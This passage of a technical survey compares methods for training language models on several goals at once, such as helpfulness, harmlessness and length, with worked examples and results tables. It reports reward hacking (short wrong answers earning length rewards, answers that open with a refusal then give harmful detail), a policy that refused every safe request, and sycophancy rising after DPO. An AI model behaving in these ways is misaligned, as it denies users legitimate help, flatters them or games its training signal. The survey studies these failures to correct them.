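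| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary reward, the model became concise but lost accuracy. With GDPO and the conditional reward, it became more accurate than the original model and still wrote far fewer overlong answers.

Conditional rewards could also put safety above helpfulness for every individual answer. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being safe, and its helpfulness score counts only if it is safe. In the lock example, the working instructions would score 0, the refusal 1 and the locksmith answer 5. This is the order a strict hierarchy requires, and it doesn't depend on a limit on average harm. Liu and colleagues tested conditional rewards only on length, so their results don't show how well this would work for safety, where a model judges whether an answer is safe and can be wrong.

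### Learning from answers on which the goals conflict

Even after separate normalization, an answer can be above average on one goal and below average on another, so its advantages partly cancel when they are added. GD²PO (Group-Dynamic Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization), a June 2026 method, leaves such answers out of the update. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPDPO* that this discards too much. In their tests, about 23% of the answers GD²PO removed matched the correct tool calls when there were two rewards, and 27% when there were three.

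Their October 2026 method is Group Pareto-Dominance Policy Optimization, or GPDPO. It looks for pairs in which one answer is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose three answers have these scores:

| Answer | Correctness | Length score | Compared with the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.4 | Higher, lower |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | Lower, lower |
| C | 0.0 | 0.9 | Lower, higher |

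GD²PO would remove A and C, because each is above average on one goal and below average on the other. GPDPO still learns from the preference for A over B, because A beats B on both goals. It learns nothing from comparing A with C, since each is better on one goal.

The extra loss for a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big),$$

where $u$ is the answer's average log-ratio per token. This is almost the DPO loss. The main differences are that it averages over tokens and that its reference model is the policy that just wrote the answers, which changes after every round of sampling. GPDPO adds this loss to the ordinary reinforcement learning update with a weight of 0.1. So one of the newest methods for separate rewards uses a form of online DPO on the pairs where the goals don't conflict.

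Xu, Chen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models with three rewards, for correctness, length and format. They tested the models on the 597 questions of API-Bank, a benchmark for using software tools. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | 1.7B, two rewards | 1.7B, three rewards | 4B, two rewards | 4B, three rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.5% | 59.8% | 64.8% | 64.2% |
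| GDPO | 61.0% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 62.3% |
| GD²PO | 62.5% | 62.5% | 64.7% | 63.3% |
| GPDPO | 65.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% | 65.3% |

GPDPO came first in all four columns, but each figure comes from one training run, and some of the leads are tiny. On the larger model with two rewards, it beat GDPO by three questions. GDPO did worse than plain GRPO in the last column, so it doesn't help in every setting.

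Xu, Chen and colleagues also tested choosing the preferred answer in each pair by its total reward. Accuracy on the smaller model with two rewards fell from 65.0% to 61.8%. The extra pairs helped only when the preferred answer was no worse on any goal, which supports the idea behind the method.

These experiments use rewards that a program can check, so the GDPO and GPDPO results do not show how the methods handle learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. Scores from learned reward models are noisier, and conflicts between them may be harder to resolve.

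### When the policy exploits a reward model

A policy exploits a reward model when it produces answers that score well without being good. Extra reward models can make this easier to detect, because a developer can see which score is rising. But each one also adds new errors to exploit.

Mu and colleagues report that an early run with human safety labels produced a policy with a perfect safety score that refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had compared several answers to each safe request, but only a third of these sets included a refusal as a bad example. As a result, the reward model gave unnecessary refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Safety labels made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, yet the missing examples were enough to make the policy refuse safe requests.

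To fix this, Mu and colleagues added a refusal as a bad example for every safe request. Using DPO instead of a separate reward model wouldn't have supplied the missing examples, because DPO would have learned from the same incomplete labels. The rules avoided this problem because they penalized any unnecessary refusal the policy wrote.

Safe RLHF produced a subtler failure, in which researchers attacking the first-round model found answers that opened with a refusal but then gave harmful information. Dai and colleagues regard this as an intermediate stage in improving both goals. It might also happen because the language of refusal lowers an answer's cost score while the details raise its helpfulness score, although they didn't test that explanation. They collected new labels on the latest model's answers each round, which could help correct such errors in the next reward and cost models.

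A simple programmed reward can fail too. In the mathematics experiments, models trained with GRPO and GDPO both earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while their correctness dropped. Short answers could easily earn this reward even when they were wrong, until the conditional reward removed those points.

### What separate rewards cost

Safe RLHF needs more memory than ordinary PPO. Its reward and cost models are each as large as the policy, and its PPO step has to estimate the expected cost as well as the expected reward. With a separate network for each job, it uses six models instead of the usual four. If each model has 7 billion parameters stored at two bytes per parameter, the parameters alone take up 84 GB, compared with 28 GB for the two models in DPO. Rewards for length or format don't need this extra memory, because a short program can compute them.

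This approach also has more settings to tune. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues changed the limit, the starting value of λ and how quickly λ changed. They also reduced the weight on a term that kept the policy close to its original instruction data, from 8 to 2 and then to 1. Rules need less human labeling, but someone has to write them and check the grader. Mu and colleagues labeled 518 answers by hand for this purpose. They also found that hand-set weights generally led to more unnecessary refusals than fitted weights.

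None of these experiments included a DPO baseline. Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with PPO trained on overall verdicts and PPO with fixed weights, and Rame and colleagues compared merging with PPO trained on weighted sums. Mu and colleagues compared PPO policies with different rewards, while the studies of GDPO and GPDPO used versions of GRPO. The results support keeping goals separate when a developer already uses reinforcement learning, but they can't show that DPO would have done worse with the same separate labels.

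## Experiments that extend DPO to conflicting goals

DPO can also train on separate labels. The simplest method gives each goal its own preference pairs and its own DPO loss, then trains the policy on a weighted sum of the losses. For helpfulness and harmlessness,

$$\mathcal{L} = w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{helpful}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}},$$

where the developer chooses a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, call this DPO loss weighting. It needs no reward model, but it can harm one goal while improving the other, and it doesn't lead to the policy that maximizes the weighted sum of the goals' scores.

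### What goes wrong with a weighted sum of losses

At each training step, each goal has a direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve it fastest, which is the negative gradient of the goal's loss. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and this direction is (4, 1) for a summary's quality and (−1, 1) for its concision. If the two goals have equal weights, training moves the parameters along the average of the two directions, (1.5, 1).

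We can calculate this step's effect on a goal by multiplying the step and the goal's gradient entry by entry and adding the results. The effect is 1.5 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 7 for quality, a large improvement, and 1.5 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −0.5 for concision, so the summaries get less concise. Concision gets worse even though it has half the total weight, because the gradient for quality is larger. A step along (0, 1) would have improved both goals.

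The other problem is that training on a weighted sum of DPO losses reproduces the pooling error. If every pair has a label for each goal, the weighted sum is exactly the DPO loss on pooled labels mixed in the same proportions. In the earlier example, answer A led answer B by 5 points on helpfulness and trailed by 2 on harmlessness. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted sum of the scores favored A by 0.8, but the pooled labels favored B, and so do the weighted DPO losses.

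### MODPO: a DPO loss with a margin from reward models

Multi-objective DPO (MODPO), the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids the pooling error. It applies the DPO loss to one goal's preference pairs and gets the scores for the other goals from reward models. Suppose the first goal has weight $w_1$ and supplies the pairs, and the second has weight $w_2$ and a reward model $r_2$. As before, $\Delta(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio. The loss is

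$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)] - w_2\,[r_2(y_w)-r_2(y_l)]}{w_1}\right).$$

The reasoning follows the derivation of DPO. Under the best policy, β times the difference in log-ratios equals the difference in total score, where the total score is now $w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$. Subtracting the difference in $w_2 r_2$ and dividing by $w_1$ leaves the difference in $r_1$, which the first goal's labels give information about.

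In the example with answers A and B, let helpfulness supply the labels and let a perfect reward model score harmlessness. The helpfulness labels favor A with probability σ(5), so the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 5. Write $M$ for β times the difference in log-ratios between A and B. Then

$$\frac{M - 0.6 \times (-2)}{0.4} = 5, \qquad M = 0.8.$$

Zhou and colleagues prove that MODPO has the same optimal policy as RLHF with a weighted sum of reward models.

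MODPO therefore doesn't need reinforcement learning, but it needs a reward model for every goal except one. A developer can train these reward models once and reuse them for any set of weights, but must train a new policy for each set.

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 samples from BeaverTails, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also tested it on long answers to questions about Wikipedia text, where general human preferences conflicted with relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO matched or outperformed RLHF with weighted reward models across a range of weights, and used about a third of the computing resources.

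Zhou and colleagues compared two methods that both used separate signals for each goal, only one of which used reinforcement learning. The studies of Safe RLHF and GDPO did not make this comparison. The result gives no reason to think that conflicting goals require reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning depends heavily on tuning, and Zhou and colleagues had more reason to tune their own method than the reinforcement learning one.

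### SafeDPO: safety first, without a reward model

MODPO still uses weights, so enough helpfulness can make up for harm. SafeDPO puts safety first by changing the labels. Its dataset, as *Suan* describes, adds a safe-or-unsafe mark for each answer to the usual preference pairs. According to *BSO* (2026), another paper on safety training, SafeDPO reverses the pairs in which annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In the lock example, this turns helpfulness labels into the same strict-priority labels as before.

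SafeDPO also subtracts a fixed margin inside σ when one answer is safe and the other is not. In the worked example of the DPO loss, the value inside σ was 0.5 in favor of the preferred answer, and the loss was 0.474. Subtracting a margin of 2 lowers that value to −1.5 and raises the loss to 1.70. The weight on the pair's update rises from 0.378 to 0.818, so training pushes the two answers apart for longer. *BSO* points out that the margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the objective.

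As *BSO* describes it, the reversal doesn't affect pairs with two unsafe answers. The more helpful answer is still labeled as preferred, so the policy could learn to favor detailed instructions for a crime over vague ones. A developer can remove these pairs, which also helped DPO in the older comparison with PPO.

Two related methods keep helpfulness and safety separate for longer. SACPO uses DPO to train a policy first for helpfulness and then for safety. Constrained DPO, or C-DPO, adjusts the balance between the goals during training, much as Safe RLHF adjusts λ. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* reports that C-DPO achieved significantly higher rewards than a version of safe RLHF under the same safety constraint. This is further evidence that enforcing a limit on harm doesn't require reinforcement learning.

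### AMoPO: weights that follow the model's confidence

*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) removes both the reward models and the reference model. A large language model scores each answer on helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. Each goal has its own version of the training prompt, which includes the goal's name and the score. The loss compares the two answers' average log-probability per token under each version of the prompt and takes a weighted sum of the results.

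AMoPO sets these weights during training, using the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens in the answers. It draws a number for each goal from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as those probabilities, then rescales the numbers so that they sum to one. A goal gets more weight when the policy assigns higher probabilities to the text.

This adjustment is probably small. If the three numbers were 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the formula would give weights of 30%, 33% and 37%. It also isn't obvious why confidence should determine importance, since a model can be very confident when it writes something harmful. Developers with their own priorities can use fixed weights instead.

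Liu, Ruan and colleagues report that AMoPO outperformed earlier methods by 28.5%. Their main tests are general chat benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares overall quality. These benchmarks don't measure whether a method improved one goal but made another worse. The published loss also uses the same preferred answer for every goal, so the labels never rank two answers one way for one goal and the opposite way for another.

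### RACO: correcting a step that harms one goal

RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives) tries to fix the problem in the example with two gradients. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start with a separate DPO loss for each goal and change how training combines the gradients. Each step of training has five parts:

1. Compute the gradient of each goal's DPO loss on a batch of pairs.
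2. Average the gradients using the developer's weights.
3. Find the mixture of gradients that would most help the goal that benefits least from the weighted step.
4. Clip the mixture by lowering each goal's share to the developer's weight for that goal if it is higher.
5. Rescale the mixture to a fixed fraction $c$ of the weighted step's length, and add it to the weighted step.

In the example, the weighted step was (1.5, 1), with length 1.80. With $c = 0.4$, the correction has length 0.72. Concision benefits least, and the best mixture consists entirely of its direction, so the correction is (−0.51, 0.51). Adding this to the weighted step gives (0.99, 1.51). Quality still improves, by 5.47 instead of 7, and concision improves by 0.52 instead of getting worse.

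The correction comes from an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent. Clipping is new and is meant to keep the correction from favoring a goal the developer considers unimportant. Chen, Li and colleagues illustrate clipping with a toy model in which two goals, weighted 5% and 95%, prefer opposite answers on every prompt. Without clipping, the first goal makes up 69% of the correction mixture and the second 31%. Clipping lowers the first goal's share to 5% and leaves the second at 31%, so the correction mostly serves the second goal. The table shows the losses after 100 steps (lower is better).

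| Method | Loss for goal 1 (5% weight) | Loss for goal 2 (95% weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| Weighted sum of losses | 2.87 | 0.06 |
| Correction without clipping | 1.77 | 0.19 |
| Correction with clipping | 2.19 | 0.12 |

Clipping moves the result toward the developer's weights, as intended. But all three methods leave the model worse on the first goal than it was before training, so RACO doesn't always improve both.

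Clipping also can't prevent every overcorrection. In the example with quality and concision, the mixture contained only concision. Lowering concision's share doesn't change the mixture's direction, and the fifth part of the step then restores the mixture's full length. The correction would therefore be applied at full strength even if the developer had given concision a weight of only 5%. The paper's proof treats this as a case where clipping has no effect.

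Chen, Li and colleagues also prove that if training converges, it ends at a point where the gradient of the ordinary weighted sum of losses is zero. RACO therefore handles conflicting gradients differently from loss weighting but can end only at the same kind of point. It does not remove the pooling error, because the final policy still depends on a weighted sum of losses and not on a weighted sum of scores. The proof assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, whereas real training uses small batches.

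### How RACO did on summaries

The first test used summaries of Reddit posts. People chose the better summary in each pair, and the shorter one was automatically labeled more concise. The two goals had opposite winners in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, a level of direct conflict that few DPO experiments have had.

Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B with RACO, AMoPO and a weighted sum of DPO losses, using five weights for quality from 0.2 to 0.8. On 2,000 held-out pairs, they measured how strongly each model favored the winning summary for each goal. When the weights were unequal, AMoPO and the weighted sum generally improved the goal with more weight and worsened the other. RACO improved both goals and gave the best set of trade-offs on both models.

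The measure itself shows where this advantage came from. For each pair, the score for a goal is σ of the difference between the log-probabilities of the winner and the loser. If the two goals have opposite winners, the difference changes sign, and the two scores always sum to one:

$$\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1.$$

No method can raise both scores on a pair whose labels disagree, so RACO's improvement on both goals must have come from the pairs in which the better summary was also the shorter one. That improvement is still useful, because a model trained on a weighted sum of losses apparently learned less from those pairs.

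A second test scored the models' summaries with one judge model for quality and another for faithfulness to the post. A polished summary can include claims that the post doesn't make, so these goals can conflict too. RACO again had the best trade-offs, especially at weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

### How RACO did on safety

For the safety test, Chen, Li and colleagues used the helpfulness and harmlessness labels from BeaverTails. They trained the instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's answers with those of AMoPO and loss weighting on both goals, giving priority to harmlessness. Each cell gives RACO's win rates against the other two methods.

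| Starting model | Equal weights | Helpfulness weight of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, instruction-tuned | 50.6%, 59.0% | 53.0%, 66.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 64.5%, 49.4% | 53.6%, 54.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 48.8%, 47.0% | 54.8%, 63.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 59.0%, 71.1% | 70.5%, 76.5% |

RACO was usually ahead, but often by a small margin. Every win rate is a multiple of 1/166, which suggests that each comparison involved no more than 166 judgments. With so few judgments, chance alone could easily produce a win rate between about 42% and 58%, and half of the results in the table fall within that range.

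When helpfulness had a weight of only 0.2, RACO lost one comparison on the Qwen base model and both on the instruction-tuned Gemma model. Chen, Li and colleagues explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, and the judge penalized this.

The same priority may have helped RACO when helpfulness had a weight of 0.8. In one example, a user plans to damage the brakes on someone's bicycle. The AMoPO model's response calls this a great plan, while the RACO model's response advises against it and suggests talking to the other person. RACO's response is clearly better, but the judge would also have rewarded a method that ignored the developer's weights and always put safety first, so these win rates don't show how well RACO follows the weights.

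These tests compared RACO only with AMoPO and loss weighting, both of which train directly on preference pairs. Chen, Li and colleagues did not include MODPO or any form of RLHF. They say MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights, but Zhou and colleagues train the reward models once and reuse them. The results therefore show that RACO is a good way to use DPO with several sets of labels, but not how it compares with methods that use reward models.

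Vu and colleagues later used RACO's clipped correction with equal weights to train models on two to five goals. They compared ways of choosing which labels to collect, keeping the training method and number of labels the same. On PKU-SafeRLHF, choosing labels by how much they were likely to change the policy, rather than at random, raised Qwen3.5 9B's average reward from 9.37 to 10.72 and the reward on its worse goal from 5.43 to 6.74. With four or five goals, the gains in average reward were usually less than half a point on scores of around 70 to 80.

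The experiments also showed that leaving out every pair on which the goals conflict can make the policy worse. These pairs show which answer is better under each goal when there is a trade-off, so a model trained without them has less to learn from.

### DPO on pairs where the goals agree

Akhil Agnihotri's thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, includes a DPO model trained only on pairs in which two reward models preferred the same answer. It isn't a test of DPO on pooled labels, which would have included pairs on which the reward models disagreed.

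The thesis compares this model with MODPO and two methods that use reward scores more directly. Rewards-in-Context (RiC) trains a model to follow target scores in the prompt. PARM trains a single reward model that covers all the goals and takes the user's priorities as an input. The thesis also introduces MOPO, which maximizes how often the policy's answers win on the main goal while requiring a minimum win rate on each of the others. MOPO assigns a weight to each stored answer and trains the policy to imitate the answers with the highest weights, so it doesn't need reinforcement learning.

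The table gives normalized rewards for Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, after training for three goals at once. The first three rows show RLHF with a single reward.

| Training | Helpful | Humorous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for helpfulness only | 0.76 | −0.42 | −0.23 |
| RLHF for humor only | −0.81 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| RLHF for harmlessness only | −0.79 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| DPO on pairs where the goals agree | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
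| MODPO | 0.04 | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| RiC | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PARM | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| MOPO | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

RLHF with one reward did very well on the goal it was trained for and badly on the other two, so replacing DPO with RLHF isn't enough when a developer has several goals.

DPO on agreeing pairs beat MODPO on all three goals here, but MODPO did better in most of the tests with two goals. The thesis compares the two methods on helpfulness and harmlessness for five models. MODPO scored higher on both goals for three of them, including Mistral 7B, where its scores were 0.41 and 0.39, compared with 0.32 and 0.30 for DPO. For the other two models, each method scored higher on one goal.

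Methods that could use reward scores or set minimum win rates usually did better than both. This fits the finding that conflicting pairs are useful, since DPO wasn't trained on any. But the result doesn't show that DPO would still have done worse if it had been trained on the separate labels for all the pairs, as RACO is. The experiments also used the same reward models to determine which pairs agreed and to compute the final scores, which may favor methods that train more closely on those models' scores.

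MOPO wasn't always the best method either. PARM was more harmless than MOPO in the three-goal test. On Mistral, PARM scored 0.48 for helpfulness and 0.47 for harmlessness, while the same version of MOPO scored 0.45 and 0.47.

### Do the prompts cause the conflict?

Huang, Lin and colleagues, whose single-goal runs traded helpfulness against safety, explain the conflict differently. They argue that much of it comes from prompts that let the model do well on only one goal. For example, a request for help opening a neighbor's lock tests safety, while a question about boiling an egg tests helpfulness.

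In one experiment, a model wrote 16, 32 or 64 answers to each prompt. Generating more answers didn't noticeably increase the number that were both safe and very helpful. Each preference pair built from these answers used the highest-scoring safe answer as the preferred one and, where possible, the lowest-scoring unsafe answer as the rejected one. With 16 answers per prompt, after DPO on pairs for both goals together, 99.5% of the model's answers were harmless and its win rate on helpfulness was 54.4%. With 64 answers per prompt, the figures were 99.4% and 54.3%.

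The prompts may not be the only cause. All the samples came from the same model, and a model that habitually refuses might never write the locksmith answer, however many samples are drawn. The scoring instructions also matter because they define helpfulness as how directly and fully an answer does what the user asked, regardless of whether the content is dangerous. Under that definition, a safe answer to a harmful request can hardly score well. Giving credit for a useful alternative would reduce the measured conflict on the same prompts.

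### Rewriting the prompts

Huang, Lin and colleagues propose MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), which creates prompts that each contain two requests. It starts with unsafe requests that led to unhelpful answers and combines each one with an ordinary question. A language model then writes four realistic versions of the combined message. For example, a user might ask how long to boil an egg and also mention that they need to open the neighbor's lock. A good answer says how long to boil the egg and refuses to help with the lock.

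The model being trained then writes eight answers to each version. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marks each answer as safe or unsafe, and a reward model with 27 billion parameters scores its quality. MORA discards versions for which all eight answers are safe or all are unsafe. It keeps the remaining version with the largest gap between the best safe answer and the worst unsafe one, and uses those two answers as the preference pair for DPO.

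These pairs teach the model to treat the two parts of a message differently. This is useful because refusing the whole message would be safe but wouldn't answer the question about the egg. The instructions for the lock are still both helpful and harmful in the combined prompt, and MORA resolves this conflict by always choosing a safe answer over an unsafe one.

Huang, Lin and colleagues made 5,856 of these pairs and used them in place of ordinary safety data. The table shows results on Llama 3 after training for safety and helpfulness together.

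| Training | Harmless answers | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| Merged DPO policies | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| DPO on pairs chosen by reward | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| Online DPO with weights in the prompt | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

Every method that used a DPO loss, including plain DPO on mixed data, did better than SFT on both goals. MODPO also did better than plain DPO on both.

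The largest difference comes from the choice of training pairs. For the fifth row, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the pair with the largest gap in score. The share of harmless answers was 38 points higher than with DPO on the existing mixed data. MORA also selects pairs this way, so most of its improvement in safety may come from the selection rather than from the combined prompts. The combined prompts may explain more of its 9-point lead over the fifth row in helpfulness.

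The safety results are also partly circular. Llama Guard 3 helped choose MORA's training pairs and then classified the final answers as harmless or harmful, so training may have taught the model to produce answers that this classifier labels harmless. The helpfulness test used ordinary prompts from AlpacaEval, and the safety test used harmful requests from AdvBench. Few prompts in either test require a single answer to balance the two goals, so a model can do well on both by recognizing which kind of prompt it has received.

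In another experiment, Huang, Lin and colleagues kept 10,000 ordinary safety samples and added as many as 5,000 MORA samples. Harmlessness stayed above 97%, and the win rate on helpfulness rose steadily to 73%. They didn't, for comparison, add the same number of ordinary prompts with pairs chosen by the same two models, so it's unclear how much of this gain came from the combined prompts and how much from extra, better-chosen data.

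### Which methods need reward models, and which let priorities change

MORA trains with the DPO loss but depends on a reward model to choose its data. A method that uses DPO may therefore still need a reward model, and it may or may not let the developer change the balance between goals without retraining.

| Method | Does it need a reward model? | Can priorities change after training? |
|---|---|---|
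| Weighted DPO losses | No | No |
| SafeDPO | No | No |
| AMoPO | No, but a large model scores the data | No |
| RACO | No | No |
| Merged DPO policies | No | Yes, by changing the mixture |
| MODPO | Yes, for every goal except one | No |
| MORA | Yes, to choose the training pairs | No |
| Online DPO with weights in the prompt | Yes, to label new answers | Yes, by changing the prompt |

A "no" in the last column means that the developer has to train another policy. Annotators don't have to label the data again if the developer has kept the original labels.

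Merging, as in rewarded soups, is the only method in the table that both needs no reward model and lets the developer adjust the balance between goals after training. In the tests by Huang, Lin and colleagues, the merged policy was safer than plain DPO but less helpful. MODPO beat the merged policy on both goals.

Neither of the two adjustable methods lets a developer rank one goal strictly above another. SafeDPO and MORA come closer, because they rank the safe answer above the unsafe one whenever a pair contains one of each.

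## What developers use in practice

Some of the best-documented training recipes use both DPO and reinforcement learning. Several from 2024 and 2025 start with SFT, then use DPO, then reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's 2026 reports describe a lot of reinforcement learning but no DPO stage.

Much of this reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks a math answer or runs tests on code, so it isn't RLHF. Developers mostly use learned reward models for chat quality and other goals that a program can't check.

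### Llama 3 and Tülu 3

Meta used both a reward model and DPO for Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The reward model picked the best of several sampled answers for SFT, and Meta then trained the resulting model with DPO on preference pairs. Most of these pairs came from the latest rounds of data collection, in which Meta's best models so far wrote the answers. This kept the data closer to on-policy than an old public dataset would have been. Meta set β to 0.1 and modified the training to keep preferred answers from becoming less likely.

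Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less computing power for large models and performed better, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) chose DPO for a different reason. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that Ai2 wanted a simple, efficient method and didn't want to put more resources into investigating PPO. Its choice is therefore weaker evidence for DPO than Meta's comparison. Ai2 collected 354,192 preference pairs, with answers from its own SFT model and other models. It used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, which reduces the pull toward long answers. The final training stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

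Meta changed the order for Llama 4 in 2025, running online reinforcement learning after SFT and finishing with a light round of DPO to fix remaining problems with response quality.

### DPO for reasoning in Olmo 3

Developers had mostly used preference training to match human tastes. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 used DPO to improve math, coding and reasoning as well.

Olmo 3 Think is a model that reasons at length before it answers. After SFT, Ai2 found that training it further to imitate Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made it worse. Ai2 then improved it by running DPO on 200,000 prompts, each with a preferred answer from Qwen3 32B and a rejected answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a far weaker model. The idea, called delta learning, is that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when it no longer benefits from copying the better one.

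The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter version after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (math) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

DPO accounted for nearly all of the gain in coding and most of the gain in math and chat. Reinforcement learning accounted for all of the gain on IFEval, where a program can check whether an answer follows instructions. Ai2 also found that reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after SFT.

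About 6% of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets, and the rest covered chat, math, code, science and other subjects. For every prompt, Ai2 labeled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. This let Ai2 label the data without explicitly deciding how much safety should count against helpfulness.

### A DPO stage that NVIDIA left out

NVIDIA tested DPO on a narrow problem for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). The model sometimes tried to use a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when the prompt hadn't provided one. To correct this, NVIDIA had the model write 32 answers to each of 2,000 math and science problems. NVIDIA ranked correct answers above incorrect ones and, when no tools were available, marked any answer that tried to use one as the worse of its pair. This gave about 50,000 preference pairs, although 10,000 or fewer worked about as well.

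Training took only 50 steps with 128 examples each.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | False tool calls before | False tool calls after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.9% | 84.6% | 1.25% | 0% |
| GPQA (science) | 65.2% | 69.2% | 8.33% | 0.7% |

DPO nearly eliminated the false tool calls, and the model became more accurate. But NVIDIA left DPO out of the released model because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. Lambert's *Lecture 6* lists Nemotron 3 among recent models that used a variant of DPO, which conflicts with NVIDIA's account of Nano.

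### Scoring models behind DPO pairs

A recipe can use DPO and still depend on a model that scores answers. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023) trained a reward model on human preferences, used it to label pairs of new answers from the SFT model, and then trained the policy on those pairs with a preference loss. This pipeline uses the reward model before the policy trains, while RLHF uses it during training.

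| Recipe | What chose the better answer in DPO pairs? | Was there a scoring model elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Human annotators | Yes, to select answers for SFT |
| Tülu 3 | A language model acting as judge | The last stage used verifiable rewards |
| Olmo 3 Think | A rule that favors the larger model | Yes, a judge for some reinforcement learning |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The same rule for some pairs, a GPT judge for others | The last stage used verifiable rewards |
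| Nemotron 3 Nano (experiment) | Correctness and a rule about tool use | Yes, a reward model for RLHF |

Delta learning removes the judge, but a large model and a small one differ in many ways, and DPO can teach any of those differences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with what the user says, more than doubled after DPO. The later reinforcement learning didn't undo this.

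The DPO data in that study consisted of 125,000 delta-learning pairs, 125,000 pairs labeled by a GPT judge, and 10,000 pairs from longer conversations. Training only on the judged pairs produced less sycophancy than training only on the delta-learning pairs. A judge can therefore be worth paying for even when a cheap rule produces good benchmark scores.

Delta learning may also depend on the model being trained. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) used the same two Qwen models as Ai2. Across four sets of results, the average benchmark score changed by −0.14 to +0.32 points. Even a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model trained on the prompts designed for it gained only 0.67 points. Lambert thinks DPO suits recipes like Olmo's, which use many different teacher models, and may help less in cleaner ones.

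### How NVIDIA combines goals with reinforcement learning

For Nemotron 3 Nano's RLHF stage, NVIDIA trained a reward model on two kinds of safety pair, which ranked safe answers above unsafe ones for harmful prompts and real answers above unnecessary refusals for harmless prompts. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI lacked examples of the second kind when they accidentally trained a policy to refuse everything. NVIDIA could also have trained on these pairs directly with DPO.

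NVIDIA added a separate reward for brevity. For an answer of length $\ell_i$ in a group of answers to the same prompt, the calculation starts with

$$w_i = 1 - \frac{\ell_i - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

It then subtracts the group's average $w$ and multiplies the result by 0.5. For answers of 100, 200 and 600 tokens, $w$ is 1, 0.8 and 0, which average 0.6, so the rewards change by +0.2, +0.1 and −0.3. The model's hidden reasoning gets a similar adjustment.

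Another optional bonus of 0.5 goes to the shortest answer, but only if its quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile. As with the conditional length rewards tested with GDPO, a bad answer can't earn this bonus by being short. NVIDIA reports that the model became 30% less wordy without losing accuracy.

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all its reinforcement learning tasks at once was more stable than training on them one after another, and gave the policy fewer chances to exploit the rewards. Training on them one after another often damaged abilities the model had already learned. Still, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a separate RLHF stage, after the verifiable tasks and software engineering, to improve instruction following, robustness and the quality of conversations.

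### Specialist models for different goals

As NVIDIA added more tasks, each one contributed fewer examples to a training batch. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a 550-billion-parameter model, NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teacher models and combined their skills in a single student model.

The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt evaluates each token $y_t$ given the text before it, $s_t$. The training signal is

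$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid s_t).$$

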